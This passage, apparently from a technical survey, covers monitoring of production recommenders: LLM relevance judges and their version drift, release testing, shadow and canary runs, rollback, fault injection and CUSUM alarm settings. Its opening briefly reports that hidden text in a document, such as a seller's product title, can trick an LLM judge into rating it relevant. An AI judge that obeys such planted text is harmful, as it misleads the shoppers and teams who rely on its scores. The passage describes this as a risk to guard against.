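*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues that, in search engines, ranking a document and judging its relevance are the same prediction problem, so the judge's score is also fallible and can't serve as the correct answer. If the ranker and the judge use similar language models, they may make similar mistakes. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports that LLM judges tend to favour rankings by other language models. It also cites evidence that text hidden in a document can trick a judge into rating the document as relevant. A dishonest seller might try this in a product title.

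A judge can still recognise diapers beside beer. The two test accounts are likely to be more reliable for detecting a loss of personalisation, because a program only has to count the products that appear on both pages.

### When the judge changes

An outside company usually owns the model behind an LLM judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that providers may update or retire models without notice, so teams need to test their judges repeatedly. OpenAI did give six months' notice of its plan to remove o3 from its standard service on 11 December 2026. Target uses o3 through an enterprise service, so that date may not apply to MOSS.

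Switching to another model would take more than changing the model name in the settings, because a prompt that works well with one model can work poorly with another. When Target's researchers gave the deployed prompt to GPT-5, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, which is close to random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.668.

Even a small update to an LLM judge can make its scores nearly useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

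If something similar happened to MOSS, its drift check could miss it. Suppose a new judge gave 93% of product pairs a 6. The average score would move from 5.5 to about 6, and the alert rate would fall from 28% to 7% or less. The drift check responds to increases in the alert rate but not decreases, and the change in the average is too small to trigger it. The monitor would then have a silent error, and Target might take the drop in alerts as good news.

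A team can guard against this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. If the score for the same beer and diapers example rises from 1 to 6, the judge must have changed. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 such checks before a new version goes into use. Nesen and colleagues intend their drift check to be used alongside a fixed set.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes these fixed examples into the normal stream of work and runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the fixed examples' scores. If only the product alarm goes off, the product has probably become worse. If the fixed-example alarm goes off first, or soon after the product alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. In tests on chatbot answers, it detected a change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a change to a stricter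 prompt, it gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats a simple statistical test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

If the judge and the product go wrong at the same time, the method is designed to attribute the problem to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. A real fault in the product could then stay hidden until the team has repaired the judge and scored the product again.

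Fixed examples also become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can stop agreeing with people even if the model stays the same, because the cases it judges change. If Target began selling a new kind of product that the judge scored wrongly, the scores for beer and diapers would stay correct. The team would find the problem only by having people label some of the new recommendations too.

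## Fourth view: test each change and limit its reach

The engineer who renamed "camping" to "outdoor" on 3 March could have found the fault that afternoon by running the weekly job on a copy of the renamed data. The trial run would have produced the blank categories before any shopper got a worse list.

People who favour testing changes observe that a working recommender seldom breaks by itself; usually someone has changed the code, a setting or the data. If a test finds the fault at that point, no user has seen a bad list, and the engineer knows where to look for the cause. Monitoring is a poor substitute in their view. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, writes that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first discovered in public.

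Several of the documented cases fit this account. Uber's 45-day gap in fare data came from an experiment in its app. At the Boston hospital, three of the four faults came from an accidental edit, a software upgrade and an identifier that changed in another system.

### What broke in one Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, studied the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the way the pipeline spreads its work over many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning.

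*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* attributes 60 of the 96 outages, or 62.5%, to causes other than machine learning. Typical causes were a scheduler that ran jobs incorrectly, or a job that joined data from several sources incorrectly. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, reports that 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The first count leaves 37.5% for machine learning rather than 30%, perhaps because "inherent" is a stricter test.

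The study supports release testing only indirectly. If most failures are ordinary software failures, the usual software precautions should prevent many of them. McGlohon puts an "incorrectly validated rollout" first in her list of usual causes, but she gives no share for it, and the next item, overload, needn't involve a release. So we don't know how many of the 96 outages a test before release would have caught.

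The sample is also a single, unusually old pipeline. Underwood (2021) says in *SRE for ML* that quality problems in stable models often come from causes such as stalled pipelines or the configuration of the live servers. A younger recommender might have more faults in the model itself. The study also counts outages that people noticed, so it may be weak evidence about silent errors. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* describes failures specific to machine learning as less common but harder to detect.

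### Tests before any user sees the change

The earliest check, static analysis, examines code without running it. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) presents a version that looks for silent faults in notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) that use random forests, a common type of model. It found faults in 10% to 18% of the notebooks, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It took less than a second, so a team could run it on every change. The notebooks were experimental scripts, though, and the method can't fully detect some faults that matter in recommenders, such as future leakage.

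Another check comes after training, just before the model goes to the live servers. Zinkevich advises teams to test the model on held-out data at this point, and reports that many teams check its AUC. A problem found then needs only an email to the engineers, but the same problem in a live model may mean calling someone out at night.

The team can then replay past requests, for example by running 10,000 requests from last week through the old and new versions and comparing the lists. *Human Analysis of the System*, which reproduces part of Zinkevich's guide, recommends measuring the symmetric difference (the items that appear on only one of the two lists), with more weight for items near the top.

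The weighting matters. Suppose two new versions each keep seven of the tent buyer's top ten products in their old places and replace the other three. If each place's weight is one divided by its position, the ten weights total 2.93.

| New version | Places replaced | Overlap | Share of the weight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9 and 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 / 2.93 = 11% |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 | 7 of 10 | 1.83 / 2.93 = 63% |

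Both versions have the same overlap, but B replaces the products that the shopper is most likely to look at.

### How much overlap is enough

The minimum overlap required for a release should depend on how much the release is meant to change the lists. The team should first run the current version against itself, since a change in stock or a tie between two products can alter a list. If the average overlap is 9.6 products out of ten, a change that only tidies the code should also give about 9.6, and an average of 9.3 would be reason enough to stop it.

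For a new ranking model, the team has to judge the overlap against its earlier releases. If the good ones had average overlaps between 6 and 9, an average of 5 needs an explanation. A very high overlap is also suspicious. If a supposedly new model averages 9.6, someone may have released the old one again by accident, a deployment error that *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* lists.

An average can hide a small slice here just as it does with click rates. Suppose a tidying release breaks the favourite category for campers, who make up 2% of requests, and their overlap falls to 2:

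0.98 × 9.6 + 0.02 × 2 = 9.45

This passes the limit of 9.3. But suppose that when the current version is compared with itself, only 10 of the 10,000 requests have three or fewer products in common. The fault raises that number to about 210, so a second limit of, say, 50 such requests would stop the release.

Replay measures how much two lists differ but can't determine which is better, so a fault in a new ranking model can go unnoticed among the changes its engineers intended. Someone still has to read the lists that changed most. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, a 2025 article by Murphy and Underwood in the magazine ACM Queue, describes the same difficulty with chatbots. A test that expects the answer "Two" to "How many legs do humans have?" will flag a more thoughtful answer that mentions people with one leg or none.

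Replay can also miss the fault. If both versions read feature values that the shop saved with the old requests, the test never runs the live code that computes those values.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request and records its output, while the shopper sees only the old version's list. The new version has to use the features that the live system supplies. A shadow run would probably have exposed the fault in Pinterest's model for predicting purchases, which relied on features missing from the live system.

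Uber includes shadow runs in the release process for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning, and planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. The automatic version of these runs mainly checks for drift in the predictions. Teams with complex business rules can write their own checks instead, which takes more work to set up.

Engineers can use the same run to compare live and offline feature values. They log the inputs the new version received for perhaps 1,000 requests, recompute them in the training pipeline, and count the differences. Uber also requires both pipelines to fill in missing values the same way and to mark them as missing instead of silently replacing them with a constant. Under that rule, the toy ranking's default of 0.6 could not have been mistaken for a real match score.

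The drawback is that a shadow run produces no feedback, because nobody can click on a list that nobody sees.

### Releasing to 1% of traffic

To get feedback, the team has to show the new version to some users. In a staged release, also called a canary release, the team sends perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. If the results look good, the team raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%.

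In the invented shop, 1% of traffic is 10,000 sessions a day. Suppose the new version halves the click rate from 5% to 2.5% for everyone who gets it. The drop reaches three standard errors after about 680 sessions, which takes less than two hours. By then the shop has lost about 17 clicks. If it had released the new version to everyone, it would have lost about 1,700 in the same time.

A narrow fault takes much longer to detect. If clicks halve in only 2% of sessions, the new version needs about 1.7 million sessions before the overall drop reaches three standard errors, which would take 171 days at 1% of traffic. No team would wait that long. Uber, for example, retrains many of its models every day or every week. The small release limits the harm to 200 affected sessions a day instead of 20,000, but only until the team moves to the next stage.

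Murphy and Underwood raise this problem in general terms. They say that clear evidence may take longer to collect than the release schedule allows, because a model's behaviour depends on what users do. They add that companies often run several models at once, and that these can influence each other and leave the team without a stable baseline.

### Why a model is hard to roll back

If a release goes wrong, the team can roll back to an earlier version. Rollback is one of the main ways engineers keep releases reliable, according to *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study. Uber's platform automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits during a staged release.

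Those triggers suit crashes and overloads, but a typical silent error would not set off any of them. The shop would need to add other triggers, such as the click rate or the number of fallbacks. Many teams lack the measurements for this. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners said they did not monitor their models' performance in live use.

The team also has to decide what to restore. Engineers can usually fix ordinary software by correcting the program and releasing it again, but a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on the serving program, the model and the data together. Murphy and Underwood point out that the serving program often does little more than load the model and pass requests to it, so rebuilding it usually achieves nothing. Building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months for the largest models. A shop that trains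 its ranking model every night could have a new one by morning, but it would be no better if it were trained on faulty data.

Restoring an old model can also cause a fault. Suppose the shop renames "camping" to "outdoor" on Monday, updates the jobs that use the name, and releases a model trained on the new name on Tuesday. On Wednesday the new model turns out to have an unrelated bug, so an engineer restores the old one. The old model was trained only on "camping", so it can't use the favourite category of any camper. Google similarly warns in slides from 2018 that old models might not be reusable.

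The shop can reduce this risk by storing the model, code and settings as one set, and regularly testing whether the previous set still works with today's data. Murphy and Underwood's definition of a model's version is broad enough for this because it includes the training data, any later adjustments to the model, and the filters and policies around it. Even after a complete rollback, the logs still contain the clicks people made on the bad lists.

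### An owner for every dataset

An engineer can test a change properly only if they know what depends on it. Someone who works on the catalogue may rename a product category without ever having heard of the job that computes favourite categories. Zinkevich advises large teams to know who created or maintains each feature column, and to pass on that person's knowledge before they leave. McGlohon adds that the owners of the data should know where and when the model needs it, and that everyone should know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

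For the shop, this could be a list that names the owner of each dataset and every job that reads it. Before renaming "category", the catalogue engineer would look it up, find the weekly job and ask that job's owner to try the new name.

It is harder to say who owns the quality of a model. Underwood called that question "unsolved" in 2021, but he offers a rule of thumb in Resilience in Action's *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*. If a new model is bad, its developers should fix it. If a model that has trained every day for two years suddenly gets much worse, the infrastructure team should suspect its own systems, and if five other teams' models get worse at the same time, it can be sure its systems are at fault. The rule only works if someone notices that the models got worse. Underwood describes a group of 12 or 13 reliability engineers who support thousands of models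 and can't know what each one is for.

### Uber's safety score

Uber has a similar problem of scale. Its machine-learning platform, Michelangelo, has more than 400 active uses and runs over 20,000 training jobs a month. In 2025, Uber described a score that shows how well each family of models is protected. It combines four indicators:

| Indicator | What Uber measures | What a high value leaves open |
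|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Share of live models evaluated in the last 30 days | Whether the newest version of a model that retrains daily was the one evaluated |
| Shadow runs | Share of releases tested on live requests | How large a difference would stop a release |
| Unit tests | Share of the code, old and new, that small automatic tests cover | Whether the data is right |
| Performance monitoring | Share of live models with active monitoring and alerts | Whether an alert would go off for a small slice |

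By the middle of 2025, over 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. The score measures which precautions are in place, not how many faults they stop, so a model family could score well and still have silent errors. Uber tracks accuracy and drift in a separate set of scores.

Hue, the tool that compares live features with training data, continues the checks after release. It also monitors the model's predictions, including their calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Engineers can break down the results by region or by the program that made the request. In high-risk cases, Uber can block a new model until the team resolves the problem.

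The company says regressions that "once lingered for days now surface within hours". This is hard to check because the company publishes no incident counts from before or after the change. It is also unclear whether the claim includes faults that affect only a few users.

### Faults that arrive without a release

Release tests run only when the shop releases something, so they miss faults such as a refresh job that stops because a password has expired, or a maps supplier that switches to kilometres without telling anyone. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of current practice, found that teams measure their own pipelines from incoming data to predictions, but that gaps at the boundaries between systems make faults harder to detect.

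Supporters can reply that new data is also a change. McGlohon lists updates to raw data next to changes in programs and settings, and recommends automatic checks for anomalies in feature data. A shop that tested each file from its maps supplier could catch the switch to kilometres. This is a good answer, but it adopts the first view's data checks. It also doesn't help with the stopped job, because no new file arrives to be tested. To catch that, the shop needs a deadline for each update. Zinkevich suggests finding out how much quality a system loses when its model is a day, a week or a quarter old. A similar test on a table would show how strict its deadline should be.

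Release tests can miss a table that has stopped updating, even if a new model is trained and tested every night. Tonight's model and last night's both use the same old table, so they produce similar lists and the new model passes. New models can keep passing this way every night for six months.

Release tests also miss faults that lie dormant for longer than a staged release lasts, as Facebook's ranking bug did from 2019 to October 2021. The first of Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 affected few requests until a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it far more common. A staged release of that change might have revealed the damage, but rolling back the change would have left the original bug in place.

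Testers can expose some dormant faults with invented records. At the Boston hospital, the alert for patients on amiodarone applied only after a year of treatment. A test patient with the drug's new identifier and a start date 13 months in the past would have revealed the missing alert on the day the identifier changed, but someone would have had to think of that case.

### Planting faults to test the alarms

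Because some faults will get through, supporters of this view also want to test the monitors by planting faults, which engineers call fault injection. The shop could do this without giving anyone a worse list. It could blank out a feature in a shadow run to test its data checks, and run its outcome alarms on a copy of the logs with half of one slice's clicks deleted.

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the shop plants 20 faults and its alarms catch 14, the rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Even if the alarms caught all 20, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults. The trial would also include only the kinds of fault that the engineers had thought of.

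*From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a working version of this idea, though for AI systems that answer questions using documents they look up, not for consumer recommenders. In its tool, RAGLog, a developer chooses a stage of the system, a type of fault and the number of questions to affect. The later stages then receive the altered output, and the tool reports how often it detects the affected stage, which tests diagnosis as well as detection. Some faults, such as removing a relevant document, can be introduced only for questions for which the developer already has the right passages.

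Other researchers inject faults to test the model instead of the monitor. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (2023) corrupts input data, much as Uber did when it removed fare components in a simulation, and measures how well a system handles the errors. Such a test shows how much harm a fault would do, but not whether anyone would notice it.

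A planted fault can test the staff too. Naveed and colleagues argue that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities and an organisation's ability to act, as well as accurate detection. The shop should therefore keep timing after the alarm goes off, until the person responsible has found the cause, so that it measures its diagnosis delay as well as its detection delay.

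## Where the views part: false alarms, missed errors and delay

Supporters of each view can name faults their method caught or would have caught. They disagree about whether a data alert means recommendations have got worse, how long a monitor should wait before raising an alarm, and which faults each method misses.

### Does a data alert mean worse recommendations?

Shankar and Parameswaran doubt that it does when the alert comes from a statistical test on a single feature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, converts D, the largest gap between a feature's live and training cumulative distributions, into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. With n rows in each sample, the p-value is approximately:

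p ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

Suppose the share of the shop's visitors who live within two miles of a store rises from 40% to 40.5%, and the gap is no larger at any other distance. D is 0.005. With 100,000 rows in each sample, p is about 0.16 and there is no alert. With a million rows in each, p is about 3 in 100 billion, far below any usual threshold, even though the change is just as unimportant.

The number of features adds to the problem. If a team tests 20,000 features a day at the 5% level, it should expect about 1,000 alerts a day even when nothing has changed. Shankar and Parameswaran ask what an engineer should do when told that a few features have shifted significantly, since the alert doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

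Supporters of data checks can reply that this is an argument against p-values, and that an alarm can respond to the size of a change instead. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tried this. Engineers were notified whenever the share of rows with a value for some feature dropped by more than 30%. There were so many false alarms that they silenced the notifications. Some engineers spent months adjusting the threshold, but gave up because the best setting varied greatly between datasets.

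A large change in a feature can be harmless. Shankar and colleagues note that a feature the model hardly uses can go blank or fill with garbage while the predictions stay about as accurate. In a system with tens of thousands of features, some are broken at almost any time. Meta wanted to use the alerts to stop newly trained models from going live, so false alarms could leave users with an outdated model and missed errors could give them a broken one.

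### What counted as a failure at Instagram

Shankar and colleagues then tested several kinds of data check against actual drops in model performance. They used two datasets from Instagram, each with about 30 days of data from the summer of 2022 and at least 20,000 features. The models predicted whether a user would click on a recommended photo or video.

The researchers worked with Instagram's engineers to define three signs of failure: a rise in the model's cross-entropy loss above its average for the previous seven days, poor calibration of the predicted probabilities, and a fall in clicks below their seven-day average. Cross-entropy loss measures prediction error and penalises confident mistakes heavily. A day counted as a failure if it showed any of the three signs, and the researchers repeated the analysis at three levels of severity.

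| Level | Rise in loss | Calibration error | Fall in clicks | Failure days, first dataset | Failure days, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 or more | 0.3 or more | 0.3 or more | 33% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.04 or more | 0.4 or more | 0.4 or more | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.06 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | 17% | 44% |

An engineer checked that the failure days corresponded to real problems that the team needed to fix.

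The researchers compared five methods, all of which reduce each day's data to summary statistics and compare them with earlier days:

- The baseline, an earlier method from 2021, combines seven statistics for every feature and measures how far the day is from the most similar earlier days.
- The completeness method looks for features that have lost many of their values.
- The z-score method counts how many standard deviations each feature is from its average for the past week, and ignores small deviations.
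- The Wasserstein test measures the total area between two cumulative distributions instead of the largest gap.
- GATE, the researchers' own method, calculates six statistics for each feature and converts them to z-scores. It then averages the z-scores within groups of correlated features and compares the result with the closest earlier days that had no failure.

The main difference is how features are grouped. A video app might record whether a person watched for one, two and five seconds. If the player breaks, all three features change, and a monitor that treats them separately raises three alerts for one fault.

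### What the comparison found

The engineers insisted on a minimum recall because a monitor that misses most failures is useless. The researchers therefore set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the failure days, then measured the method's precision, the share of its alerts that fell on failure days.

In the first dataset, the best method's precision averaged 2.9 times the baseline's. GATE had about twice the precision of the other methods at the first two levels, and the Wasserstein test matched it at the third. In the second dataset, the improvement over the baseline was only 1.3-fold. GATE had the highest precision at every level, tying once with the Wasserstein test. The 2.1-fold improvement mentioned earlier is the average for the two datasets.

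A 2.9-fold improvement partly reflects how poor the baseline was. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the baseline's precision was at most 34% at one or more levels. A monitor that raised an alert every day would have caught every failure with a precision of 17% to 33%.

The results also depend on very few failures. A month with failures on 17% of days has about five, so a method must catch all five to reach 90% recall. If one is hard to recognise, the threshold must be low enough to catch it, which may let in many false alarms. One unusual day could therefore change the ranking of the methods.

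The study supports Shankar and Parameswaran's complaint about separate alerts for each feature, but it also shows that better data checks can give more reliable warnings. Some of the remaining false alarms may have been real errors, because the study measured failure over all the data in a day. A fault that halved clicks in 2% of sessions would probably not have made that day a failure, so the study would have counted a correct alert as a false alarm. Slow damage from a stale table would not count as a failure either, because the seven-day average would fall along with the daily figure. Data checks could therefore be more precise for small or gradual silent errors than the study suggests.

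The definition could also be too broad. If a holiday reduced clicks and changed many features at once, an alert that day would count as correct even though nothing was broken. The engineer's review makes this less likely.

Shankar and colleagues found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised many false alarms at Meta, whereas Singh found very few in the simulation described earlier and recommended the test. The two studies defined false alarms differently. Singh drew samples from data that never changed, so any alert was false. Meta's data changed all the time, and an alert counted as false if the model still worked. Meta also used a different version of the test, which compares 99 percentiles of each feature and takes the largest difference. If 1% of the values are extreme outliers, the top percentile can jump and trigger an alert even though the other 99% of values are normal.

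Some data alerts did coincide with worse predictions. Škrlj and colleagues report that when the important feature at Outbrain went missing, the effect on model quality became detectable after a slight delay.

A team could settle much of this question with an experiment. It could copy its live requests, damage some features slightly and others severely, and rank the same products with and without the damage. For each data alert, the team would know how many shoppers' lists had changed and by how much. It would still need people to respond to the changed lists or judge them to find out whether they were worse.

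### Rare faults make most alarms false

The share of alerts that are false depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the monitor is. Nesen and colleagues tested Target's LLM judge on 466 search results, of which 39.9% were bad. It caught 91% of the bad results, and 76% of its alerts were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 19% of the good results.

Suppose the judge made errors at the same rates on results that were mostly good. Its precision would fall sharply:

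| Share of results that are bad | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 39.9% (Target's test) | 76% |
| 17.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 5% |

Shankar and colleagues say that most of Meta's data pipelines fail on one day in seven or less. This is one reason to give more weight to Instagram's first dataset than to its second, which had failures on about half of all days. A small recommender with a few silent errors a year would need a far lower rate of false alarms than either dataset required.

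### How CUSUM trades delay for false alarms

A monitor can avoid many false alarms by waiting for more evidence. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one day's value is more than three standard deviations from normal. It often misses small but lasting changes, because no single day looks unusual. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations from day to day:

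S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Each day, the method adds z_t to a running sum S_t and subtracts an allowance k, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The value z_t is the number of standard deviations between that day's value and the normal one, counted as positive in the direction the team is worried about. If the sum would become negative, it restarts from zero. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds the threshold h.

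Suppose the shop's click rate is normally 5% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and a fault lowers it by about one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten invented days might look like this:

| Day | Click rate | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4.79% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.94% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.73% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.85% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 4.97% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
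| 7 | 4.76% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.82% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 4.91% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.79% | 1.4 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No day comes close to 4.55%, the level at which a Shewhart chart would raise an alarm.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of observations before an alarm. For a team that checks once a day, this is the average number of days. The CUSUM figures are for k = 0.5 and h = 5, with one sum for falls and another for rises.

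| Size of the change | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

CUSUM detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often run both charts together. The best value of k is half the change the team wants to catch. According to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), this value gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms.

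In the earlier dilution example, the fault lowered the overall click rate by only a third of a standard deviation. By a standard approximation, the settings above would take about 85 days to detect it. If the shop reduces k to one sixth and raises h to about 11, the average delay falls to about 55 days and false alarms stay as rare as before. The shop also doesn't need to know when the fault began. But 55 days is still a long time for a fault that halves the clicks of the people it affects.

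A team can also make the chart more sensitive just after a repair or the release of a new model by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. If a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, the average delay in detecting it falls from 10.4 to 6.35 days, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 days.

### A hundred thousand monitors

One false alarm every 465 days is tolerable for one chart. But Uber's important datasets have more than 50,000 columns in total, so two statistics per column would already require 100,000 charts, before any division by city or app version. At the standard settings, these would produce:

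100,000 / 465 ≈ 215 false alarms a day

If an engineer needs ten minutes to check an alert, checking 215 alerts takes about 36 hours. A team could reduce the number of alerts by raising h. In the next table, k stays at 0.5. The row for h = 5 uses the textbook figures, and the other rows use the same approximation as before.

| h | Days between false alarms on one chart | False alarms a day on 100,000 charts | Average delay for a change of 1 standard deviation |
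|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 170 | About 590 | 8 days |
| 5 | 465 | 215 | 10 days |
| 6 | About 1,290 | About 80 | 12 days |
| 8 | About 9,600 | About 10 | 16 days |
| 10 | About 71,000 | 1 or 2 | 20 days |

Each extra unit of h cuts the false alarms by nearly two thirds but delays the detection of a small change by two days. Raising h from 5 to 10 therefore reduces the false alarms from 215 a day to one or two, and a small change is found ten days later. The added delay is much shorter for a large change. When the engineer renamed "camping" to "outdoor", the share of blanks jumped by ten standard deviations, which adds 9.5 to the sum every day. The alarm goes off on the first day with h = 5 and on the second with h = 10.

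Data checks and outcome alarms therefore need different settings. A broken column often moves by many standard deviations, so a data monitor can use a very high alarm threshold and still detect the fault quickly. A fault that affects few people moves the overall click rate by only a fraction of one standard deviation, so a monitor with a high threshold would take far too long to detect it.

These calculations assume that the normal level is known and that the values are independent and follow a bell curve. In practice, one high day often follows another, which brings false alarms closer together. The gaps between false alarms also vary widely. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, simulated a CUSUM chart with an average of 370 days between false alarms and found a median of 255 days. Because features are related to each other, the 215 alarms would not arrive evenly, and a holiday could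 set off thousands in one day.

### When false alarms become delay

Too many alerts can delay the discovery of a real fault even if the alarm goes off at once. Suppose a team gets about 216 alerts a day, one of them real, and can open only 20, chosen at random. The team has a 9% chance of opening the real one that day. If the fault triggers a new alert every day, the team will take about 11 days on average to open one.

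With h = 10, the team could open every alert and would notice the renamed category on the second day, even though the monitor is slower at this setting. For a change of one standard deviation, the total delay would be about 20 days at either setting. The alert would spend half of that time waiting in the queue at h = 5, while at h = 10 the whole delay would be the time the monitor takes to detect the change.

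Engineers who face a long queue may stop opening alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2021 case study of an industrial machine-learning project in which most engineering teams ignored data validation alerts. The alerts didn't show which rows or columns were broken, and the rules behind them needed too much manual upkeep.

Target chose a prompt that produces fewer alerts but misses more errors, partly so that its reviewers could keep up with the queue. This can be sensible, since an alert that nobody opens doesn't help a shopper. But the size of the review team then partly determines which errors Target finds.

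### Grouping and ranking alerts

Grouping charts reduces the number of alerts without raising the threshold. If the shop sorts its 100,000 charts into 1,000 groups of 100 and monitors each group's average, it will have about two false alarms a day at the standard settings. When the charts in a group normally move together, their average varies about as much as each chart does, so a fault that shifts the whole group by one standard deviation will still take about ten days to detect.

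Averaging can hide a fault in a single feature, however. If one chart in the group jumps by ten standard deviations, the group's average moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation. This could be a serious weakness of GATE too, because it also averages within groups, and Shankar and colleagues say that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. How much this matters depends on where faults occur. A typo in one column affects one feature, but a broken log can damage every feature a team built from it. The shop could cover both cases by adding a strict chart for each feature. With h = 10, the 100,000 charts would raise only one or two false alarms a day, and a ten-standard-deviation jump would take two days to detect.

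Ranking keeps all the alerts but puts the most unusual first. GATE ranks groups by how unusual they are, then ranks the features within each group. At Meta, this led engineers to an audio bug that they had failed to find for several days, possibly the one described earlier. The team already knew that something was wrong, so the ranking shortened the diagnosis rather than the detection.

Shankar and colleagues chose not to rank Meta's alerts by each feature's importance to the model, because importance scores change whenever a model is retrained and calculating them took too much computation at that scale. Pinterest's daily tests suggest that the computation required may no longer be a decisive objection, at least for a system of Pinterest's size.

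There is little dispute about how to calculate the trade-off between delay and false alarms, but teams lack the numbers they need to do it: how large their silent errors are in standard deviations, how often they occur, and how long an alert takes to check. A company could collect these by recording the outcome of every alert and, for each real fault, the date of its first effect. The Instagram study reports precision and recall but no delays in days, so readers can't tell whether GATE's extra precision came with slower detection.

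### Which faults each view misses

The next table compares the four views on seven kinds of fault. "Found" means that a company or researchers have described a case in which the method revealed the problem. Every other entry is an inference from how the method works.

| Fault | Check the data | Watch what users do | Judge the recommendations | Test each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature goes missing | Found (Outbrain) | Should find it in a large or separately watched slice | Test accounts should find it; a judge without shoppers' histories would probably miss it | Should find it if a release causes it |
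| A table stops updating | Should find it from the table's age | Found after weeks (the app with about 20 models) | Test accounts with new purchases should find it | Would probably miss it |
| Training-serving skew | Found (a delivery company, LinkedIn) | Would probably miss it if there was never a healthy period | Would probably miss it | Found, but not the cause (Pinterest) |
| An error in a candidate source or backfill | Would probably miss it | Would probably miss it on rarely viewed products | Found (Target) | Should find it if the code is new |
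| A job swaps shoppers' values | Column checks would miss it | Should find it | A judge with raw purchase histories should find it | Should find it if the test runs the job |
| A demotion rule stops working | Would probably miss it | Might show a rise in clicks instead of a fall | Found, but not the cause (Facebook) | Would miss it while it has no effect |
| One machine in a thousand miscalculates | Would miss it | Would probably miss it | Test accounts might find it | Would probably miss it |

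The "found" entries show what a method can detect, but counting them would be a poor way to compare the views, because what each company found depended on the method it had. Target's judge found its errors, and Outbrain, which had a feature monitor, gives a missing feature as its example. None of these companies describes running all four methods on the same fault.

Tests of changes are at a particular disadvantage in such a count because a fault stopped before release affects no users, leaves no incident to investigate, and gives the company little reason to write about it. The third and fourth columns also include very different tools. Two test accounts and an LLM judge both examine recommendations, but their strengths are almost opposite.

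Tests on held-out data can miss faults in the logs. Shankar and colleagues point out that such a fault is likely to damage this data in the same way as the training data, so the new model passes. They add that engineers at Meta often need longer to repair the fault than the model takes to retrain, which can be a matter of hours. Several damaged models may therefore pass the test before the repair is ready.

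To compare the views fairly, a company would have to plant faults in one system, run all four methods on it at once, and count each method's false alarms over the same period. If false alarms weren't counted, the most sensitive method would always look best.

### One fault through all four views

The details of each check matter a great deal, as a constructed example shows. One Monday, a new version of the shop's app stops sending each shopper's favourite category. This version accounts for 2% of the shop's million daily sessions. Shoppers who use it get mostly bestsellers, and their click rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

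**The data.** The favourite category is normally blank in 10% of sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. It is now blank in every session on the new version, so the overall share rises to:

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 100% = 11.8%

This is nine standard deviations above normal, and a daily check would raise an alarm that night. A check by version would show 100% blanks for the new version, but would have to compare it with the other versions because it has no history of its own.

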